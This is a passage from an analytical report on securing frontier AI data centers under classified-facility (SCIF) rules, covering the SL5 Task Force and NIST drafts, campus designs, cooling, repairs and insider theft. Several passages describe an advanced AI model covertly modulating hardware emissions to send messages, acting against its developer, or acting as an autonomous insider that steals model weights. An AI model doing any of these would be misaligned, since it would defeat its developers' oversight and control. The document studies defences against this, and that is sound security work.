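| Review of the design and security plan | Mostly fixed if the buildings are identical |
| Vetting construction workers | Grows with the workforce |
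| Installing radio shielding | Grows with floor and roof area |
| Inspecting pipe, duct and cable openings | Grows mainly with power and cooling |
| Final inspection and accreditation | Repeats for each separately accredited hall |
| System authorization | Repeats with major changes of hardware or software |

The Corps' cost factors support this division between fixed work and work that grows with size. The size factor for construction falls from 0.60 for the smallest SCIFs to 0.30 for those of at least 50,000 square feet, so larger projects spread some of the work over more floor area. The factor for shielding stays at 1.00 at every size. The model gives no further discount above 50,000 square feet, and planners in 2012 probably had little experience with anything much larger.

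The number of alarm sensors may grow more slowly than floor area. Cofer and Rau say that standard practice is to concentrate sensors at the perimeter and on likely routes to classified material, rather than cover the whole interior. They also recommend combining several SCIFs into one where possible, which reduces the cost of construction, alarms and accreditation.

Abilene's eight buildings opened between September 2025 and November 2026, each with more power than the whole Utah center. If each building had needed its own accreditation, officials would have had to approve one about every seven weeks. They might manage that with a repeated design and inspectors permanently on site. With the waits that contractors report today, builders would finish several more buildings before officials approved the first.

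## Whether the classified rules can be applied to an AI campus

Several groups published draft security standards or proposals for AI data centers in 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, borrowed most heavily from the SCIF rules. It works with AI developers, data center companies and government security specialists. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

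### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 for the Task Force in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and chips with special security features. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

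For buildings, the draft uses an "applicable subset" of ICD 705 that depends on what the owner wants to prevent. A company worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys might need fewer measures than one that also fears sabotage, theft of research ideas or an AI model acting against its developer. The draft doesn't match individual requirements to these threats, so an architect could not yet design a building from it.

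The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is enclosed to SCIF standards, and every computer with a network path to protected information must be inside one. A Black Zone has no such path, although it may be in the same building. The network in the Red Zones does not connect to outside networks.

Within this network, "weight enclaves" contain the computers that train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave must be in a single physical facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely on other machines in the Red Zones, but without direct access to the weights.

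Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft doesn't specify a speed limit, but at one megabit per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. The same connection could carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team. A thief could shorten the 185 days by compressing the weights or taking only part of them, so the owner would want a speed limit low enough to leave a wide margin.

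Racks in an enclave need shielded enclosures, which may have to reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The shielding is partly meant to stop ordinary eavesdropping, but Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. They have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels, which affects the cost because every power cable and cooling pipe that enters a shielded rack could let signals out.

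The largest change from ICD 705 is that the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the building instead of the government's accrediting official. A private vetting scheme with five levels replaces government clearances. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

In some other respects, the draft is stricter than the published SCIF rules. It requires soundproofing for Red Zones in general, whereas the SCIF rules require it only where people discuss SCI. It calls for radio shielding that a government reviewer might waive on a large controlled site. It also requires a protected cable route, with hardened conduit and alarms, for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, encrypted or not. Ordinary SCIF rules require one only for unencrypted traffic.

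Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with supplements for AI data centers and for secure AI workspaces. This is reasonable because the current specifications do not clearly cover large cooling pipes. Thiergart and colleagues also cite the 2020 edition of the construction specifications and the 2016 edition of the accreditation standard, but officials have since revised both.

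### What NIST and the Foundation for American Innovation add

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and divides the computers into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management.

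These zones describe functions, and a single room could contain all four. NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, supply chains and personnel to a related project, so the draft can't replace ICD 705. NIST guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve them.

NIST appears to be working toward a broader standard. For a 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for Security Level 3, and a framework for AI data center security. The workshop's topics also included facility construction and physical and personnel security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that federal buyers may eventually require companies to follow what NIST writes. If so, NIST could influence private campuses that do no classified work.

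*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reviews widely used security standards and concludes that none of the most common ones was designed for a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Outside classified settings, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. The review covers written standards rather than actual buildings, so some companies may already do more than the standards require.

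The classified rules therefore address stray signals, which commercial rules mostly do not. They are less useful for another gap the Foundation found. Many companies protect their networks by inspecting traffic at particular points, but the fast links between accelerators have no such points. An accredited wall would keep outsiders away from these links but would not help the owner notice misuse by a machine already connected to them.

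The Task Force and the Foundation both propose adding AI requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security measures. Data center companies that already follow the catalog could adopt such additions fairly easily. None of the three documents reports a test at a working AI campus, so they don't show whether an operator can achieve what the specialists recommend.

### The June 2026 memorandum and its roadmap

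The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days from June to write a roadmap for national security agencies' access to advanced computing. It says the roadmap should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements". Two White House officials were to lead the work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA.

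The roadmap was due in early September. No published version is known, though one may have appeared later in the fall with little notice. The memorandum does not require publication, and the same directive calls for a classified annex, so officials may have finished the roadmap and kept it secret. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cannot show whether the roadmap was finished or published on time because its audit ended on August 27, before the deadline.

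The memorandum makes the facilities subject to funding from Congress, so even a finished roadmap would not mean that construction had started. It also does not mention ICD 705 or say how large the facilities would be. The facilities are for government users, so a company seeking accreditation for its own commercial training campus would gain little from the roadmap unless the government planned to share the site.

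A separate part of the memorandum is more relevant to private campuses. It gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, which could include help with vetting personnel and physically securing data centers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that these partnerships are voluntary. The memorandum does not offer partners accreditation.

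### Three designs for a one-gigawatt campus

A campus that draws one gigawatt in total would have about 770 megawatts for its computers, or about 96 megawatts per building if the owner divided the power equally among eight buildings, as at Abilene. The owner could seek government accreditation for every building, seek it only for an enclave, or build to the same standard and self-certify.

| | Accredit every building | Accredit only an enclave | Build to the standard and self-certify |
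|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the perimeter | All eight computer buildings | One building or part of one | Whatever the owner chooses |
| Who approves it | Government accrediting official | Government accrediting official | Company security officer |
| Sponsor needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrofit | Very disruptive | Practical if the building is empty | Possible in stages |
| Training | Can use the whole campus | Limited to the enclave | Can use every building inside the perimeter |

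#### Accrediting every building

Full accreditation fits the existing rules best because officials already know how to approve a building, and they can treat eight identical buildings as repetitions of one design. The perimeter could enclose each whole building or only its computer halls, and the power yard and outdoor cooling equipment could stay outside it.

This design protects weights throughout training. It also protects research ideas if the company puts its researchers inside, but many of them probably work in offices in other cities. Those offices would need their own accreditation, or the researchers there would have to work without access to the protected material. The SL5 draft allows remote offices on the protected network if they meet the same standard.

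A new campus could follow the normal approval process from the start, but an existing one would have missed the early steps, including getting the construction security plan approved before the owner hired a builder. Officials would have to decide how much they could verify by inspecting finished walls and how much they would need to open. Concrete walls might pass, but a light metal roof could need extensive work above running machines. The owner could convert one building at a time to keep most of the campus running.

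If the campus held SCI, its computers would also need system authorization. This could become the harder requirement to meet, because developers change training software constantly and an authorizing official would need a way to accept routine changes without a new review.

#### Accrediting only an enclave for the weights

A small secure enclave inside an ordinary campus may be cheaper than securing the whole campus, and it works well for storing a finished model's weights or running the model for a limited group of users. Los Alamos did something similar when it put OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer.

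Training is much harder to fit into an enclave. The accelerators that train a model hold all or part of its weights throughout the process. The system also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that work can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that these copies are portable. If the enclave contains only a storage room, a thief can still steal the weights from the training hall.

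An enclave that also protects training therefore has to include the whole training cluster. If the owner accredits one 96-megawatt building and trains there, a job that could have used all eight buildings will take about eight times as long. The owner could still use the other seven buildings to prepare data, run experiments on less valuable models or serve older models to the public. Whether this division makes sense depends on how much of the company's computing goes to its most valuable model.

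Serving many customers from the enclave would also require a faster connection, which would make the model easier to steal. At 50 words a second for each user, the one-megabit connection described above could serve about 400 people at once. A connection 100 times faster could serve 40,000, but it could also carry a two-terabyte model out of the enclave in less than two days. Images and video would use up the capacity with far fewer users.

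Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this conflict because they have in mind mainly a company close to automating its own AI research, which would get much of a model's value from internal use. A company that depends on selling the protected model to millions of people would need another way to protect the copies that serve them. It could reserve the enclave for unreleased models, but each model would lose that protection when it was released publicly.

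#### Building to the standard without government accreditation

Self-certification is the only one of these designs a company can start without an agency. The company could choose the perimeter, build in stages and replace requirements that did not suit a data hall. Training could work as well as it would on an accredited campus if the perimeter enclosed all the training buildings.

The main weakness is that a company's own chief security officer would certify the building. A refusal may delay a product worth billions of dollars to the company. Government officials also face pressure from their missions, but they don't work for the building's owner. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open whether private certification gives meaningful assurance. An independent inspector would help, especially one with the power to publish a refusal.

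A company would also lack some of the government's information and equipment. Government TEMPEST reviewers use a classified list of threats, while a private designer would have to guess how much shielding is enough. For links between sites, the draft specifies encryption devices validated to a NIST standard, FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The NSA certifies devices to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting can match the threat, and suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

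Self-certification can still be a useful first stage. If the company keeps photographs and inspection records of everything behind the walls, an accrediting official might later accept much of the work. But the official would not be required to, so the company could pay for SCIF construction and still not get accreditation.

### Training across buildings

The SL5 draft doesn't define "single physical facility", and the definition could determine whether large training runs are possible. If the phrase means one building, an enclave on the example campus could have only 96 megawatts, and separate enclaves aren't allowed to connect directly by network. If it means one campus, the enclave could include all eight buildings.

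The requirement for protected cable routes between buildings suggests that Thiergart and colleagues intended the broader meaning, at least for some enclaves. Under that reading, the owner could lay fiber in hardened, alarmed conduit and have the accelerators encrypt what they send. The draft already requires accelerators to encrypt traffic between chips, but it says suitable ones may not be available in time.

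The ordinary SCIF rules are more permissive on this point because they allow unencrypted traffic on protected cable routes. An official could therefore accredit eight buildings, approve the routes between them and let the training system run at full speed. Alternatively, enclosed corridors between the buildings could put all eight within one continuous perimeter. Thousands of fibers would still need inspection, but the owner controls the ground they cross.

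Links between distant campuses are a greater risk. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train one model across them. This avoids the power limits of a single site, but attackers can try to intercept or alter traffic on the long routes. The SL5 draft bars such direct links between enclaves and requires staff to move large files on encrypted drives.

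Suppose a 60-day training run combines the results from all its accelerators every 10 seconds. It would do so about 518,000 times, but a daily courier would allow only 60 exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention a form of training with daily exchanges, but call it speculative. The outbound speed limit would also make sending updates electronically too slow, because an update to the whole model can be about as large as the model itself. With current methods, a developer that follows the draft would need a single site large enough for the whole training run.

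### Cooling pipes and power cables

The cooling pipes for a secure AI building are easier to manage than the common objection about the number of holes in its walls suggests. Nearly all the electricity used in a 96-megawatt building becomes heat. If water warms by 10°C as it carries the heat away, the building needs about 2.3 cubic meters of water a second. At a flow speed of 3 meters a second, 13 pipes with an inside diameter of 11 inches can carry that water in, and another 13 can carry it out.

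An 11-inch pipe has a cross-section of 95 square inches, just below the size at which the SCIF rules normally require bars in an air duct. Officials might not apply that limit to water pipes, in which case a designer could prefer a few larger ones. Either way, an intruder would struggle to get in through a pipe full of moving water. The more realistic concerns are that signals could travel along the metal or that someone could attach a device to it. Officials can address the first with non-conducting sections and the second with inspections.

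The location of the transformers affects both the number of cable openings in the secure perimeter and who has to work inside it. Delivering 96 megawatts takes about 1,600 amps at 34,500 volts, which a few sets of cables can carry, but about 115,000 amps and hundreds of cables at 480 volts. Putting the transformers inside the perimeter lets the power cross at the higher voltage, through fewer openings, but the electricians who maintain them then have to enter the secure area. Government sites in Utah and Livermore supply tens of megawatts to secure computers, though neither has published how it arranged the openings.

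A Black Zone hall might share a cooling plant with a Red Zone hall. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how to isolate such shared systems. Separate water loops connected by a heat exchanger would keep the water and most of the metalwork apart, but an attacker could still disable the shared plant, and an AI campus without cooling has to shut down within minutes. ICD 705 is mainly about secrecy, so even a fully accredited campus would need extra protection against sabotage of its power and cooling.

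### Repairs, deliveries and construction crews

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. These failures are a serious problem for training, but controlling access for the repairs is manageable. If hardware failed once an hour and each repair took two approved people an hour, repairs would take 48 staff hours a day, or six people working eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many failures would take 60 people, which a campus with about $20 billion of computers could afford.

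The owner would need those people on its own staff. The SL5 draft requires a continuous escort for any manufacturer's technician without the highest vetting level, so each outside repair would occupy some of the few people who can act as escorts. Software can reduce the number of urgent visits. Guo and Tomlinson describe systems that work around a failed machine and recompute only the lost part of a training step, so staff could leave some broken machines until a scheduled visit.

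Administrators can restart and repair machines remotely through a small management processor on each machine's circuit board. These processors work even when the main computer is off, and an attacker who controls one can bypass many other defenses. On an isolated campus, remote administrators would have to work from another secure room on the same network, so the company couldn't use an ordinary support center elsewhere.

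Failed parts need secure disposal. A broken drive may still contain part of a checkpoint, so the owner would probably have to destroy it instead of returning it to the manufacturer. New parts also pose a risk, because someone may have tampered with them before delivery. The SL5 draft requires testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance and physically inspecting critical hardware, including with X-rays. These checks could find a crude modification, but a change hidden inside a chip's design would be much harder to detect.

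Construction workers on a new domestic site generally need to be US persons but do not need clearances, so the workforce is a smaller obstacle than many descriptions of SCIFs suggest. A very large project might still struggle to find enough electricians and pipefitters who qualify, particularly while competing campuses hire without that restriction.

A campus built in phases is harder to secure. Abilene's buildings opened over 14 months, and an owner that followed the same plan would have construction crews working beside a building that already held valuable weights. The crews would be inside the outer fence, so the fence would give less warning of an intruder. The land around the first building would also protect less against eavesdropping, since an eavesdropper could be on the crew next door. Separate gates and fences would help, and so would heavier shielding on the first buildings. The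 owner could also wait until construction ends before training its most valuable models, but it would lose much of the advantage of opening in phases.

### The lack of a sponsor

A company cannot solve the sponsorship problem through engineering. US classification rules generally cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they normally do not cover a company's model, even if a foreign intelligence service badly wants it. An agency ordinarily has no reason to sponsor a SCIF for a company that neither handles classified material nor plans to.

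An AI company could gain a government sponsor through a contract. If the company trained a model on classified data or reserved a building for intelligence customers, the contracting agency could sponsor the space needed for that work. Sponsoring an entire eight-building campus would be harder to justify if seven of the buildings were used only for commercial work. Accreditation could also end with the contract, even though the company would still need to protect its model weights.

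Federal land might make cooperation easier, because a private data center on a guarded federal site would have a government landlord with experience protecting secrets. The landlord would still need legal authority to accredit commercial work. The Wilson Center reports that NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, selected the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. The project may be unrelated to classified AI, and the parties had not signed a final lease by late August.

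Congress could create a separate approval process for private AI sites, using much of ICD 705 without making the model weights classified. Government inspectors could then examine the building while the company kept ownership of its models and its right to sell them, which would also remove the conflict of interest in self-certification. The process would need money and staff, and contractors already report long waits for ordinary SCIF accreditation.

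### Secrets lost from accredited sites

Some of the worst known losses of US secrets came from people who were authorized to enter secure facilities. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, and a jury convicted Schulte in 2022.

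Agencies may handle SCI only in accredited facilities, so both men presumably took material from inside one. Neither had to break through a wall or defeat an alarm. An internal CIA review in 2017 estimated the Vault 7 loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The reviewers found that employees shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. They concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files.

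The upper estimate is several times the size of a two-terabyte model. Frontier weights are difficult to send through a slow connection because of their size, but an insider could still copy them to a portable drive. The SL5 draft could itself create this opportunity, because it relies on drives to move large files between enclaves. Encryption would make a stolen drive useless if no single employee could obtain the key. The draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on weights and suggests splitting keys between them. Either theft would have been harder if the agencies had applied similar controls to the files.

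These cases show that a company should not treat an accredited building as evidence that it has solved the insider problem. Both men had passed government background checks, which are more extensive than any a private company can legally run. Accreditation may still be useful. Foreign spies may have avoided physical attacks on the NSA and CIA because the buildings were well protected, and the public would rarely hear about an attempt that failed.

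AI companies also have a type of insider that ICD 705 was not written to address. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among the insiders who could steal or damage a model. An agent that works inside an enclave is already past the guards, and it may have legitimate access to the weights. Limits on outbound data and on what software may run could restrict it, as they would a human thief. Thiergart and colleagues expect considerable overlap between the defenses against spies and against AI models that act on their own, but their first version includes no measures specific to those models.
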